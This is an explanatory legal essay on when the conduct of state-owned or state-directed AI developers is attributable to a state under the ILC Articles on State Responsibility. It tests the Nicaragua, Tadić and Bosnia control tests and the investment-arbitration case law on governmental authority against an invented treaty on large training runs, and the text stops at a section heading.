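# When the conduct of state-owned or state-directed AI developers counts as state conduct

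## What does it mean for a company's conduct to count as a state's?

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state has committed a wrong and what it then owes to others. A state is responsible for what its ministries, soldiers and officials do, but not normally for what companies do, even companies it owns. Some developers of advanced AI are hard to place in either group. A government fund may own the firm, a ruling party may keep a committee inside it, or a defence ministry may pay for its work. If such a firm does something that a treaty forbids its home state to do, whether the state has broken the treaty depends on attribution, the legal step of treating the conduct of a person or company as the conduct of a state.

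The International Law Commission set out the rules on attribution in a 2001 text, *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries*, usually shortened to "the Articles". The Commission is a body of legal experts that works to put international law into writing for the United Nations General Assembly.

### Attribution and breach

Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who gave the project its structure, insisted on separating primary rules from secondary rules, and the field is still organised this way. Primary rules set out what states must do, such as protect foreign embassies, refrain from aggression or keep to a treaty's emissions limits. Secondary rules determine when a failure to meet these obligations counts as the state's, and what follows from it. The Articles contain only secondary rules. They apply to obligations of any kind, so a 2001 text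 that never mentions AI can apply to a future AI treaty.

The test case will be an invented treaty. Its main provision is a primary rule: no member state may train an AI model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without first notifying an international inspectorate. The treaty has no provision on whose training counts as a member state's, so the secondary rules have to determine that.

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an act or omission is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its obligations. When the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled on the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, it asked first how far the acts were legally attributable to Iran, and then whether they were compatible with Iran's obligations.

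Conduct can be attributable to a state without breaching the treaty, and the reverse is also possible. A defence ministry that trains a model above the threshold and notifies the inspectorate has acted as the state and done nothing wrong. If a company with no government ties secretly trains the same model, it does what the treaty forbids states to do, but its conduct is not attributable to a state. Attributing conduct to a state therefore does not settle whether the conduct was legal, as the International Law Commission stresses.

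State responsibility does not generally require intent or damage, though a particular primary rule may require one or the other (genocide, for instance, requires intent). The Commission gives the example of a treaty that obliges states to enact a uniform law. A state that fails to enact it is in breach, and no other state needs to show a loss. The Court repeated the point about harm in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. So a member state that trains an unnotified model has broken the invented treaty even if the model never leaves the building, and even if an official merely forgot to file the form. Under Article 3, a state also cannot plead that its own statutes allowed or even compelled what it did, so a secrecy law that barred officials from telling the inspectorate anything would not help it.

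### Why private conduct starts on the outside

A state can act only through people, so the law has to determine whose acts count as the state's. The broadest rule would include the acts of all its nationals and every company registered there. The International Law Commission gives two reasons against this. Responsibility should attach to conduct that engages the state as an organisation, and the law should recognise the autonomy of people who act on their own account, without prompting from a public authority. One could also object that such a rule would give governments a strong motive to run every firm in the country.

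By default, private conduct is not attributable to the state. An early authority is the Tellini affair of 1923, in which assassins on Greek soil killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking out the border between Greece and Albania. Jurists consulted by the League of Nations replied that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it or to pursue and try the criminal. On this view, official neglect would have been an act of the state, but the killing itself was not.

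Under that second possibility, the state answers for its own failure to restrain others, so the private act may not need to be attributed to it. In the climate proceedings, some participants argued that states do not answer for what private companies emit. The Court replied that states have a duty to regulate those companies with due diligence, so the wrongful act would be the state's own failure to regulate, and the question of attributing the companies' conduct "does not arise". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI under human rights law, with direct duties where state actors design a system and a duty to regulate where private firms do.

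How much attribution matters therefore depends on the wording of the primary rule. The invented treaty's rule covers only a member state's own training, so attribution determines which firms fall under it. Where the rule applies, diligence is no defence. If the treaty instead required each member state to take reasonable steps against unnotified training by anyone on its territory, lawyers would argue mostly about whether the steps were reasonable, and a government that had regulated seriously and been deceived would have a good defence.

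Two principles in the Commission's commentary favour opposite answers when a company has government ties. The first is that international law treats the state as a unit. Ministries, agencies and state corporations may each have their own legal personality, accounts and debts under domestic law, but a state cannot shed its international responsibilities "by a mere process of internal subdivision". The second is that international law respects the separateness of companies, so a company's acts are not the state's merely because the state founded or owns it. Most disputes about state-linked firms are in effect about which principle fits the firm in question.

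### The routes to attribution

Eight of the Articles, numbers 4 to 11, contain the exceptions and the rule from which they depart. Five matter for AI developers.

- Article 4: an organ, meaning a body that is part of the state, such as a ministry, an army or a province, acts as the state whatever function it performs.
- Article 5: a company that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, meaning powers that normally belong to the state, acts as the state when it uses those powers.
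- Article 7: organs and empowered companies still act as the state when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided they act in their official capacity.
- Article 8: a person or company acts as the state when it is in fact carrying out the conduct on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Article 11: a state that acknowledges and adopts someone else's conduct as its own makes that conduct its own.

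The other three concern organs that one state lends to another, people who step in when the authorities have collapsed, and rebels who win.

The routes differ in what a complaining state has to show. Under Article 4, it must show that the developer is a state organ. Everything an organ does in that capacity is the state's conduct, including making commercial contracts. Under Article 5, it must show that the developer had a legal power and was using it. Article 8 requires only a factual link between the state and the particular conduct, but courts have disagreed about how much control establishes that link.

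A firm's conduct counts as the state's if any one of the routes to attribution applies. If none applies, the state is not responsible for that conduct unless it gave some special undertaking. The tribunal that handled claims between Iran and the United States after the 1979 revolution required claimants to "identify with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". The same conduct can be attributed to several states at once, which could matter for a laboratory backed by two governments.

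### What standing the Articles have

The Articles are not a treaty. In 2001 the General Assembly took note of them in resolution 56/83 and commended them to governments, according to a United Nations compilation of court decisions, but it left open whether to adopt them formally. The Assembly's legal committee returned to that question in October and November 2025. According to the summary in the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, several delegations wanted a convention, to provide legal certainty and give all states an equal say. Others feared that negotiation would upset the balance of the text and unsettle rules that courts already use. The committee agreed without a vote on a resolution that left the question undecided. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 15 December 2025, according to the United Nations' *Resolutions and decisions adopted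 by the General Assembly*, and will take up the subject again in 2028.

The attribution rules bind states as custom, which means that states follow them in practice and accept them as law. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, describe Articles 4 to 11 as widely recognised custom. They cite UN counts of 163 cases that referred to the Articles between 2001 and January 2016, and a further 88 decisions in the 2025 update. Those counts cover every part of the Articles, so they are only loose evidence about attribution. Perhaps better evidence is that the four writers, two Chinese and two European lawyers, agreed on this point while working in a group whose purpose was to find where the two sides differ.

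Governments are more guarded about the text as a whole. In the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (2025), Nicole Thornton of the State Department said that certain articles go beyond existing custom, but did not name them. Thornton also described many of the articles as an authoritative guide for attributing wrongful acts and responding to them. Greg Reisman, delivering the United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), called the text a mixture of existing law and proposals for developing it, and noted that states still disagree about the proportions. Neither singled out an attribution rule as doubtful, so a government accused over an AI developer is unlikely to succeed by denying that the rules exist and would do better to argue that the facts do not meet them.

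States can also write their own rule. Under Article 55, special rules in a treaty can displace the general ones between its parties, so an AI treaty could define whose training counts as a state's. Where a treaty is silent, the general rules apply. In the climate opinion published by the United Nations, the judges applied the customary rules on responsibility because they found that the climate treaties did not displace them. The general rules apply under the invented treaty for the same reason.

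### Other meanings of the word

Security analysts use "attribution" differently from lawyers, and confusing the two senses can do harm. Chen and colleagues distinguish technical, political and legal attribution. Technical attribution uses forensic work to establish where an operation came from and how it was done. For a training run, it might draw on electricity use, chip purchases or a whistleblower's files to identify a data centre and the company that runs it. Political attribution is a public accusation by a government, often based on intelligence or strategic judgement. Only legal attribution can establish that a state is responsible. An accusation alone therefore cannot justify countermeasures, which are non-forcible and otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state may use to press a wrongdoer to comply.

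Technical evidence is indispensable, but proof that a company's machines trained a model only identifies the company. It does not establish that the company's act was the state's. Showing that the state caused the act is not enough either, because the International Law Commission bases attribution on legal criteria, not on causation alone. A training run that would not have happened without a state subsidy may therefore still not be the state's conduct.

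Chen and colleagues worry that AI systems in cyber operations may act with so little human involvement that it becomes hard to find the human conduct on which responsibility traditionally depends. This problem is mostly absent in the invented case because people decide to start the training run, and their decision is the conduct at issue, whatever the model later does.

### Three developers

Three developers, each in a state that has joined the invented treaty, now train a model above 10^27 operations. Nobody notifies the inspectorate.

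Developer A belongs entirely to a sovereign fund, an investment fund through which a government holds assets. Developer B is privately owned except for a 1% state stake that carries a board seat. It also has a party organisation, a Chinese Communist Party committee inside the company. Developer C, a private laboratory with no state shareholder, trains its model under a contract with the defence ministry.

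These facts leave open whether any official ordered the runs or even knew of them. In each case a ministry sent no notice, but the treaty requires a member state to give notice only of its own training. The ministry's silence is plainly the state's own omission, yet it breaches the treaty only if the training was also the state's. In that case, the breach was complete as soon as training began. The dispute over A, B and C is therefore about whose training it was.

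## How much control makes a developer's acts the state's?

The government behind developer A will probably reply that A is a company and trained the model on its own initiative. The complaining state must then show that the government controlled A closely enough for the training to count as the government's own. Most of the leading law on how much control is enough comes from wars in which governments funded guerrillas and militias they did not formally command. International judges have produced three tests for such cases: complete dependence, effective control and overall control. The tests differ in what a claimant must prove and in how much of the group's conduct counts as the state's if the claimant succeeds.

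### Complete dependence

Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, and the first place to look to identify them is the state's own law. If national law were the only test, a government could escape responsibility by not classifying a body as an organ. International law therefore also recognizes de facto organs, which are bodies that national law does not call organs but that depend completely on the state. As with any other organ, all of a de facto organ's official conduct counts as the state's, and a claimant does not have to show that any official ordered a particular act or knew of it.

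The concept goes back to the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. From 1981 the United States funded the contras, armed opponents of Nicaragua's Sandinista government. Nicaragua argued that the contras were mercenaries with no real autonomy, so the killings, torture and kidnappings it accused them of were acts of the United States. The Court therefore asked whether the contras depended on the United States so much, and the United States controlled them so much, that it should equate them with an organ of the American state.

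Some of the evidence suggested that the contras depended completely on the United States. The Court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, a contra force. According to Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, the CIA had chosen or approved the members of its political leadership and general staff. But the Court was not satisfied that the United States had created the contras, since members of the old regime's National Guard and civilian opponents had tried to carry on their struggle before the Americans took an interest. The contras also kept fighting after October 1984, when American military aid was no longer lawful, which they could hardly have done if they depended on it completely.

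Nicaragua had to prove actual control as well as dependence. A congressional intelligence committee had described the contras as an independent force and said the United States' only means of control was the power to end aid. The Court replied that this power could itself give a great deal of control over a group that needed the aid so badly, and it accepted that the contras had been that dependent in the early years. But it could not establish how far the United States had used that power. Without clear evidence of actual control "in all fields", the claim failed.

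The International Court of Justice (2007) returned to the test in Bosnia's case against Serbia, which concerned genocide during the Bosnian war. In July 1995, the Bosnian Serb army (VRS) led the killing of over 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*). Serbia, then the main part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, had paid the salaries of some VRS officers, and officials in Belgrade had processed the promotion of the VRS commander, Ratko Mladić. The Court did not think this made the officers Serbian organs, because the Bosnian Serb president had appointed them to their commands and, as far as the evidence showed, they took their orders from the Bosnian Serb side.

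The VRS was not a de facto organ either. It could not have carried out its most significant operations without Serbian support, but the Court held that this did not amount to total dependence. Bosnian Serb and Yugoslav leaders had disagreed about strategy, which was evidence of a "qualified, but real, margin of independence". The Court also assessed the relationship as it stood in July 1995, so the closer ties of earlier years did not help Bosnia.

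The Court said that such findings must be exceptional, because they require proof of a particularly great degree of state control. It described a de facto organ as a mere instrument of the state whose independence is a fiction. This caution makes sense because a single ruling on status would make the state responsible for everything the group did in that capacity, including acts that state officials opposed. Both claimants failed the test, although each had shown state support for the group far beyond what most owners give their companies.

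### Effective control

A claimant that fails under Article 4 can still succeed under Article 8, even if the group was generally independent of the state. It must prove that the state gave instructions for the particular operation in which the breach occurred or had effective control of it. If it succeeds, only that operation counts as the state's conduct.

Nicaragua tried to prove American control partly by pointing out that a new round of American funding had preceded every contra offensive. Its lawyers argued that the United States had therefore decided when each offensive would take place. The Court accepted that an offensive might have to wait for funds, but found this did not show that the United States had released each round to start a particular offensive, or had planned the offensive that followed.

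More direct evidence came from Chamorro, who said the CIA told the FDN not to destroy farms and crops in 1983, then told it the opposite in 1984. The International Court of Justice found it clear that the contras had planned a number of operations at least in close collaboration with American advisers. It still declined to attribute the abuses to the United States. In its view, even a preponderant or decisive American part in financing, training and equipping the contras, choosing their targets and planning the whole of their operation would not be enough without further evidence, because the contras could well have committed such acts without American control. For example, an adviser could help plan a raid on a village without deciding that the raiders would kill their prisoners.

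The United States also used another kind of agent in Nicaragua, whom it called "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets". In *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, the Italian international lawyer Cassese (2007) explains that these were Latin Americans whom American military or intelligence personnel paid and directly instructed. The Court did attribute their acts to the United States, and Cassese reads the judgment as treating these agents as wholly dependent on the United States. Under the current Article 8, the direct instructions alone would be enough for attribution.

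The Court also held the United States responsible for what its own officials had done in dealing with the contras. It found that American conduct towards Nicaragua, such as arming and training the contras, breached the rules against intervention and the use of force, and it treated the CIA as acting for the United States when it supplied a manual that advised the "neutralization" of local judges and officials.

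The same idea explains why control must exist for each operation. In 2007 the Court said that under Article 8 a state is responsible for what its own organs do when they give the instructions or exercise the control that leads to the breach. General support does not show that any official originated the act. Bosnia argued that because genocide consists of many acts spread over time and territory, the Court should assess control over the whole campaign. The Court refused, reasoning that the rules of attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrong unless a special rule clearly provides otherwise.

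That refusal has two consequences for the invented treaty. First, if A trains five models above the threshold and a ministry ordered only one of them, only that training run counts as the state's conduct, even if all five belong to one research programme. Second, a claimant could not get a looser test by arguing that unnotified training is uniquely dangerous, because the test is no looser even for genocide.

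### Instructions, direction and control

Lawyers disagree about how many standards Article 8 sets with the words "instructions", "direction" and "control". The International Law Commission calls the three words disjunctive, so a claimant needs to establish only one. Yet its commentary describes two situations, one in which private people act on a state's instructions and a more general one in which they act under its direction or control. In 2007 the Court instead grouped directions with instructions and treated effective control as the alternative. Cassese also groups direction with instructions, because both amount to telling people what to do.

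On either grouping there are at least two standards, and "control" is the difficult word. Cassese complains that Article 8 does not clearly indicate what a court would need to see if it found no instruction, directive or order. He reads the 1986 judgment narrowly, as requiring the United States to have ordered the specific operation or forced the contras to carry it out. If he is right, control adds little to instructions. The Court's formula was arguably wider, since it referred to effective control of the operations "in the course of which" the violations occurred. The Commission's wording supports the wider reading, because it requires that the state directed or controlled the specific operation and that the conduct complained of was an integral part of that operation, not merely incidental to it.

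A state might control a training run without ordering it. Suppose officials never tell A to train anything, but they release the chips for each stage, review the results and decide whether the run continues. A cannot proceed without them, and they know what they are approving. On the wider reading, this is effective control of the run. On Cassese's reading, a claimant would have to present each approval as a direction, which might succeed but is less certain. The distinction between direction and effective control also matters when a company ignores particular instructions, because in the Commission's view its conduct is still the state's if it was under the state's effective control.

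### Overall control

The third test comes from an appeal in the criminal case against Duško Tadić, heard by the UN tribunal that tried individuals for crimes in the former Yugoslavia (ICTY, 1999). The prosecution had charged him with grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, a category of war crime that existed only in international conflicts. His victims were Bosnians in the hands of Bosnian Serb forces, so the conflict appeared to be internal. It was international only if those forces were acting for the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia.

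The judges found no test in the laws of war for how much control is needed. The Third Geneva Convention refers to militias "belonging to a Party to the conflict", which implies some control but does not specify how much. They therefore turned to the law of state responsibility, although the prosecution objected that this would lead to absurd results. In their view, whether a group acts for a state is a single question, and the answer should not depend on whether a court is classifying a conflict or deciding if a state is responsible.

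They then departed from the 1986 judgment. They kept a strict rule for private individuals, whose acts count as the state's only if the state gave specific instructions or publicly approved the act afterwards. For organised and hierarchical groups, such as military units, they required only overall control. A state has overall control if it finances, trains or equips the group and also coordinates or helps with the general planning of its military activity. Money and weapons alone are not enough. If the state has overall control, the group's acts are the state's, and a claimant need not prove that the state instructed any of them.

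Cassese became the best-known defender of the test, which he had helped create as one of the five appeal judges in the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic* (1999). His main objection to effective control is about evidence. In 1986 the International Court of Justice cited no state practice for it, although a customary rule needs such practice. The Commission then built Article 8 largely on that judgment, and in 2007 the Court cited Article 8 as proof of custom. The criticism is fair, because in the relevant passages of the 2007 judgment the Court supported effective control by citing its own earlier ruling and the Commission's text.

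However, the practice Cassese cites gives his test only mixed support. He relies on an Iranian case, *Yeager*, in which revolutionary guards had acted for the new regime after 1979. Marko Milanović, a critic he tries to rebut, had argued that the case was about private people performing governmental functions and had nothing to do with control. The International Law Commission reads it similarly and places it under Article 9, which covers people who step in when the authorities have collapsed. Cassese also cites a UN Secretary-General's report on Indonesian-backed militias in East Timor, but the report found evidence of Indonesia's responsibility "even applying the strict standards" of the Court, so its finding did not depend on the looser test.

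A better example of overall control is a UN working group's 2000 report on the Al-Khiam prison in southern Lebanon. A local militia, the South Lebanon Army, ran the prison. The working group concluded that the militia was acting for the Israeli army because Israel funded it, trained it and coordinated with it militarily. The group did not look for an Israeli order behind each detention. However, a working group on detention has much less authority on the general law than the Court.

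The International Court of Justice rejected the overall control test for state responsibility in 2007. It noted that the ICTY had jurisdiction only over individuals and did not need to decide when states are responsible. It also said that logic does not require the same test for classifying a conflict and for attributing conduct to a state, since the involvement that turns a civil war into an international one may differ from the involvement that makes a state responsible for a specific act. Its substantive objection was that overall control stretches the link between the conduct of a state's organs and the state's responsibility "almost to breaking point".

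The overall control test is still used mainly for its original purpose, deciding whether an armed conflict is international. The Court said the test might well be suitable for that purpose but took no position. The test also has some support outside that field. According to the headnote of his 2007 dissent, reprinted in the Institute for Research of Genocide Canada's *Canadian Parliament Adopts Srebrenica Genocide Resolution*, the Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, preferred overall control where the state and the group share the aim of committing international crimes. Some investment tribunals have also relaxed the effective control test in cases about state-owned companies. A state that brings a claim over A's training to the Court should still expect it to apply effective control, which it has called its settled jurisprudence.

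### Over-extension or evasion

The Court objects to overall control as unfair to the state, which is responsible only for its own conduct. A government that finances a group and helps with its general plans has not done everything the group's members do. The investigators whose findings the Court cited traced the Srebrenica killings to the VRS general staff and found no sign that Belgrade had taken part in preparing them. Under the overall control test, Serbia might still have been held responsible for committing genocide. Applied to AI, the test could make a government responsible for a run that A's managers had concealed from it.

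Cassese replies that the effective control test makes it easy for states to evade responsibility. A government can fund and train a group and help plan its campaigns without giving the final order. Even if someone does give the order, outsiders will rarely find evidence of it. He points out that under Article 7 a state is already responsible for its organs when they exceed their authority, partly because nobody could otherwise prove what their orders had been. He thinks the same principle should apply to a hierarchical group over which a state systematically wields authority, since the state normally has a say in what such a group does.

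One reply to Cassese is that neither state escaped responsibility entirely. The United States was held responsible for arming the contras, and Serbia for failing to prevent the genocide. But both findings depended on primary rules that covered the state's own conduct, such as the duty to prevent genocide. The invented treaty covers only a member state's own training, so if A's run is not attributable, the claimant has nothing else to rely on. The worry about evasion is therefore more serious here than in Bosnia's case.

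The worry that a looser rule would extend state responsibility too far is arguably weaker too. It is hard to stop an army in another country from committing atrocities, but a government that pays for A's computers and helps write its research plan can ask how large the next run will be and report the answer to the inspectorate. These are reasons for treaty drafters to consider a looser rule, but a court could not adopt one on that basis, because the Court said that the test for attribution does not vary with the nature of the wrong.

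### The tests applied to developer A

A sovereign fund owns all of A, which is the only fact given so far. The table adds four alternative sets of facts and gives the likely result under each test. In the last column, overall control is assumed to extend to companies. That would be a large step, because the ICTY devised the test for organised groups of a military kind.

| What the government did | Complete dependence | Effective control | Overall control |
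|---|---|---|---|
| A minister ordered A to train this model | Nothing | This run | Nothing, if the order stands alone |
| Officials financed A and helped to write its yearly research plan, but did not discuss this run | Probably nothing | Nothing | All of A's training |
| The government announced that the country would "lead the world in AI", and the fund paid A's bills | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
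| A ministry made every significant decision, and A could not operate without it | All of A's work | This run, if the ministry decided on it | All of A's training |

The minister's order is the easy case under Article 8, easier than any in the case law on armed groups. Nicaragua was difficult because the abuses that fighters committed along the way were distinct from the operations that Americans had helped to plan. Here, the act the minister ordered, training a model above 10^27 operations, is itself the conduct complained of. The order need not mention secrecy, because once the run is the state's, the state has to give notice of it. If an official instead learned that A had already decided on the run and only told it to keep quiet, the instruction would cover only the silence, and the decision to train would arguably still be A's.

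Attribution is harder when the order is vaguer. Suppose the minister tells A to build a model that beats the best foreign system, and A's engineers know they can do this only above the threshold. The minister has not mentioned the size of the run, but a claimant could argue that crossing the threshold was an integral part of what the minister ordered. The argument is good if officials knew how much computation the task required. It is weaker if A had a method available that needed less computation and chose the larger run for its own reasons.

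"Lead the world in AI" is not an order of this kind. A could pursue the policy by training one huge model, training many small ones or designing better chips, and it could notify the inspectorate of everything it did. The policy therefore has no specific link to the unnotified run. Even the overall control test would not be met, since a slogan addressed to a whole industry does not help plan A's work, and the fund's payments are only financing, which the ICTY thought insufficient by itself. Al-Khasawneh's version would not change this, because leading the world in AI is a lawful aim.

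A claimant might add the fund's accounts to the policy as evidence. If the fund transferred a large sum to A a week before the run began, the timing would look suspicious. Nicaragua made the same argument about the timing of funding for the contras' offensives and lost. The transfer would carry more weight if the fund's papers showed that it approved the money for this run, knew how large the run would be, and could have refused.

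A single order does little to establish complete dependence, which is a matter of A's whole relationship with the government. Under the Court's two judgments, it would probably matter whether A could carry on if the fund withdrew, as the contras did when American military aid stopped, and whether the fund actually uses its power over A. Disagreements with the government would be important evidence. If A's directors once refused a ministry's request to move engineers from a commercial product to a military one, and kept their jobs, the government could cite the refusal as evidence that A had the same margin of independence the Court found in the VRS.

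## When does a developer exercise governmental authority?

Article 5 covers companies that use public powers. The International Law Commission explains that a claimant under this article does not have to show that the state controlled the conduct, and that the company may have had full discretion over what it did. Evidence that a developer can defy a ministry therefore does not help the government under Article 5.

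The rule exists because states hand some of their work to outsiders. The Commission's examples include private security firms whose guards detain and discipline prisoners, and airlines with delegated powers over immigration or quarantine. The German government argued before a League of Nations conference in 1930 that it does not matter whether a state polices an area with its own force or gives the job to an autonomous body.

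A claimant must establish that national law specifically empowered the company, that the power is governmental, and that the company was using that power when it committed the act complained of.

### The grant of power

A law that merely permits an activity does not meet the first condition. The Commission excludes laws that allow an activity as part of the general regulation of the community, and laws that give everyone a right, such as self-defence. If B needs a licence to train large models and obtains one, it is a regulated company, like a licensed bank, and the licence does not make its training state conduct.

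Much of the case law comes from investment arbitration, in which foreign investors bring treaty claims against the state where they invested. Investors often deal with a state company rather than a ministry, so tribunals have to decide whether the company's acts were the state's. In *Unión Fenosa Gas, S.A. v. Arab Republic of Egypt* (2018), a case at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, a Spanish company brought a claim over gas that Egypt's national oil company, EGPC, had agreed to sell in a contract of August 2000. According to Jorge Viñuales's survey of such awards, *Attribution of conduct to states in investment arbitration*, the Article 5 argument failed because the claimant could not point to a provision of Egyptian law "specifically authorising" EGPC to make the contract in the exercise of public authority. Egypt still lost the case. The tribunal upheld a claim about fair and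 equitable treatment and awarded more than $2 billion, according to *Egypt found liable for the shut-down of an electricity plant*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

Viñuales concludes that Article 5, unlike Article 4, does not cover de facto cases, because only a law can confer governmental authority. Article 5 therefore does not apply when a government directs a developer informally without legislating, even if the firm performs a public function.

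The law must also confer a power, not just an advantage. In *Tulip Real Estate v. Turkey*, a Turkish property trust received preferential treatment in building permits and land purchases. The tribunal held that this gave the trust no governmental authority over any person or thing. By the same reasoning, a statute that gives A cheap land and priority access to electricity does not satisfy Article 5.

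### What makes a power governmental

The International Law Commission did not define governmental authority, because beyond a certain limit the answer depends on a society's history and traditions. It gave four indicators instead: the content of the powers, how the law confers them, the purposes they serve, and how far the company is accountable to government for using them. The tribunal in *Ortiz v. Algeria* spelled these out:

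- On content, it asked whether the powers were sovereign or commercial. A sovereign act uses a power that belongs to public authority, such as refusing entry to the country. A commercial act is one that a private party could also perform, such as buying machinery.
- On conferral, it considered the legal form, which might be a statute, a regulation, a decree or a contract.
- On purpose, it asked whether the powers served public or private goals.
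- On accountability, it looked at the degree of public oversight.

The Commission did not rank the four factors, but Viñuales treats the distinction between sovereign and commercial acts as decisive. The results of applying it are not always obvious. In the awards Viñuales surveyed, tribunals classed auctioning commercial space in an airport as commercial, but modernising an airport and contracting public works as governmental. Private companies modernise airports too, so some tribunals have evidently considered more than whether a private firm could do the same work. World Trade Organization law also refers to governmental authority, but for the separate purpose of deciding whose support can be a subsidy.

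### The act itself

Many claims fail on the third condition. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. Its conduct counts as the state's when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets or buys rolling stock.

The tribunal in *Jan de Nul v. Egypt* distinguished between having governmental authority and using it in the act at issue. Vis-Dunbar (2008) recounts in *Belgium dredging companies fail in arbitration against Egypt* that two Belgian companies won a bid in 1992 to dredge parts of the Suez Canal and later accused the Suez Canal Authority of misrepresenting the size of the job. They claimed $80 million and lost. The tribunal accepted that the Authority had public powers over the canal, but found that it had dealt with the dredgers like any customer seeking a good price.

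*Hamester v. Ghana* concerned a German company's joint venture with the Ghana Cocoa Board to renovate a cocoa factory, according to UNCTAD's entry on the case in a UN database of investment disputes. The tribunal agreed that the Board's broad statutory tasks gave it governmental authority, but insisted on examining "each and every act". It regarded arm's-length price negotiations as commercial, unlike an officially imposed price. It also held that breaking a contract is not in itself a use of public power, and treated a quarrel among shareholders as ordinary business.

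*Almås v. Poland* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2016) is the most useful award for AI, because the body concerned had a statutory mandate to carry out state policy. By statute, Poland's agricultural property agency managed state farmland, worked to improve the structure of family farms and had a right of first refusal over certain land sales. It leased about 4,200 hectares to a company owned by two Norwegians. In 2009 it ended the lease, complaining that the company was misusing and mismanaging the land. The tribunal nevertheless held that "any entity that holds and rents out land" can end a lease.

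The claimants argued that the lease did not allow the termination, but the tribunal found that it did not need to decide this, because even an unlawful termination would have been a purported use of a contractual right. They also argued that the agency's real motive was a public policy of giving the land to Polish farmers, but the tribunal found no convincing evidence of that motive. Viñuales points out that the tribunal never accepted that a policy motive would have been enough to make the termination governmental. The case for attribution would have been stronger if the agency had used its statutory right of first refusal to intervene in a private land sale, because ordinary landowners have no such right.

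If a Polish ministry had been the landlord, ending the lease would have been Poland's act, because Article 4 attributes a state organ's conduct to the state, including its commercial acts. A company under Article 5 is connected to the state only by the governmental authority it has received, so the state is responsible under that Article only when the company uses that authority. A ministry's training run is therefore the state's conduct even if the ministry plans to sell the model, while A's run falls under Article 5 only if the training itself uses governmental authority. This is also why claimants often try to prove that a company is a de facto organ.

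### Sorting the work of AI developers

A developer may do several kinds of work for a government, and each needs to be assessed separately. American constitutional law offers a useful comparison. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) recounts that the scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz asked whether AI vendors supply tools that officials use to perform state functions, or perform those functions themselves. One of the tests they proposed for American courts is whether government has traditionally and exclusively performed the function. Article 5 is less strict, since it is enough that state organs normally perform the function, but the distinction between supplying a tool and performing a function is useful there too.

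Border identification resembles the Commission's airline example. If the law empowers a company to turn travellers away at an automatic gate, the refusal is the state's act. If the company's system only shows a border officer how well a face matches a passport, and the officer decides, the company has only supplied a tool, and the state is responsible for the officer's decision under Article 4.

Running a licensing or evaluation regime can also be governmental. Suppose a statute bans the release of any large model until B, the official evaluator, has passed it. A tribunal has classed the ranking of applications for support under a renewable-energy scheme as governmental, and B's decision to fail a rival's model would be much like that. But if B sells the same tests to developers who are free to ignore the results, it is providing a commercial service.

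Censorship duties are harder to classify. A law that requires every chatbot provider to block certain answers regulates the providers and does not authorise them to act as the state, even though suppressing speech for the state looks governmental. A provider that complies is changing its own product, much as a food company removes a banned additive. The law is the state's act, and it may breach human rights obligations whoever applies it. Article 5 would more plausibly cover a provider's own conduct if the law let the provider order other firms to remove material or punish them for refusing.

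A similar distinction applies to intelligence analysis. A firm exercises governmental authority when it uses a statutory power to demand telephone records. Sorting records that an agency has handed over is closer to the work analysts do for banks. A claimant could reply that this sorting is governmental too, because state organs normally carry out national intelligence work and the Commission's definition covers functions as well as coercive powers. That argument might succeed if a statute assigned the analysis to the firm.

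In targeting, Article 5 is often unnecessary. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) and *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) both conclude that when a state organ, such as a military cyber command, fields an autonomous system, Article 4 applies whether a person or the system carried out the action. So if an air force bombs coordinates proposed by C's model, the bombing is an act of the state. Article 5 matters if C's employees choose the target or launch the weapon themselves, a problem that also arises in disputes over military contractors. Few would deny that this power is governmental, but a claimant would still have to identify the law that conferred it.

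### Can training a frontier model be governmental?

The hypothetical treaty covers only training, and a developer's training does not become governmental just because the developer does other public work. A company that turns travellers away at the border on the state's behalf may still train its models as a private business. Even training the model it uses at the border looks more like a railway with police powers buying rolling stock than like that railway making an arrest.

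The argument against treating any training as governmental starts with private firms, which train frontier models under ordinary law, with their own money and for their own customers. By the reasoning in the Polish case, training is open to anyone with enough chips, data and engineers. It also involves no authority over anyone, since a training run does not detain, license or tax people. A national purpose does not obviously change this. A could train a model to strengthen the country's defences, but a private firm could do the same out of patriotism or to make a sale.

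A counterargument is that the comparison with private firms depends on the country. The Commission's reference to a society's history and traditions suggests looking at who may do the work in that state, and the practice of Californian companies is weak evidence about a state that has reserved frontier training for itself. The Commission's prison example also shows that work can be governmental even when private firms do something similar. Guarding a prison differs from guarding a warehouse commercially because the law gives the prison guard power over the inmates. In the airport and public-works awards, tribunals went further and found governmental authority in work that is largely construction. If a country can treat a new airport as a governmental project, it can arguably treat a national model the same way.

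The prison example gives less support than it appears to, because a guard's conduct is governmental by virtue of the power to detain, and training a model has no obvious equivalent. A legal monopoly does not necessarily supply one. A state that lets only one company sell alcohol has restricted competition, but the company's sales are still commercial. The airport awards give better support, though each depended on its own facts and the law in force. The argument against treating training as governmental is stronger where private firms in the same country may train comparable models. Where the state bars them from doing so, the question is open, and the answer would depend heavily on the statute.

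### What a statute would have to provide

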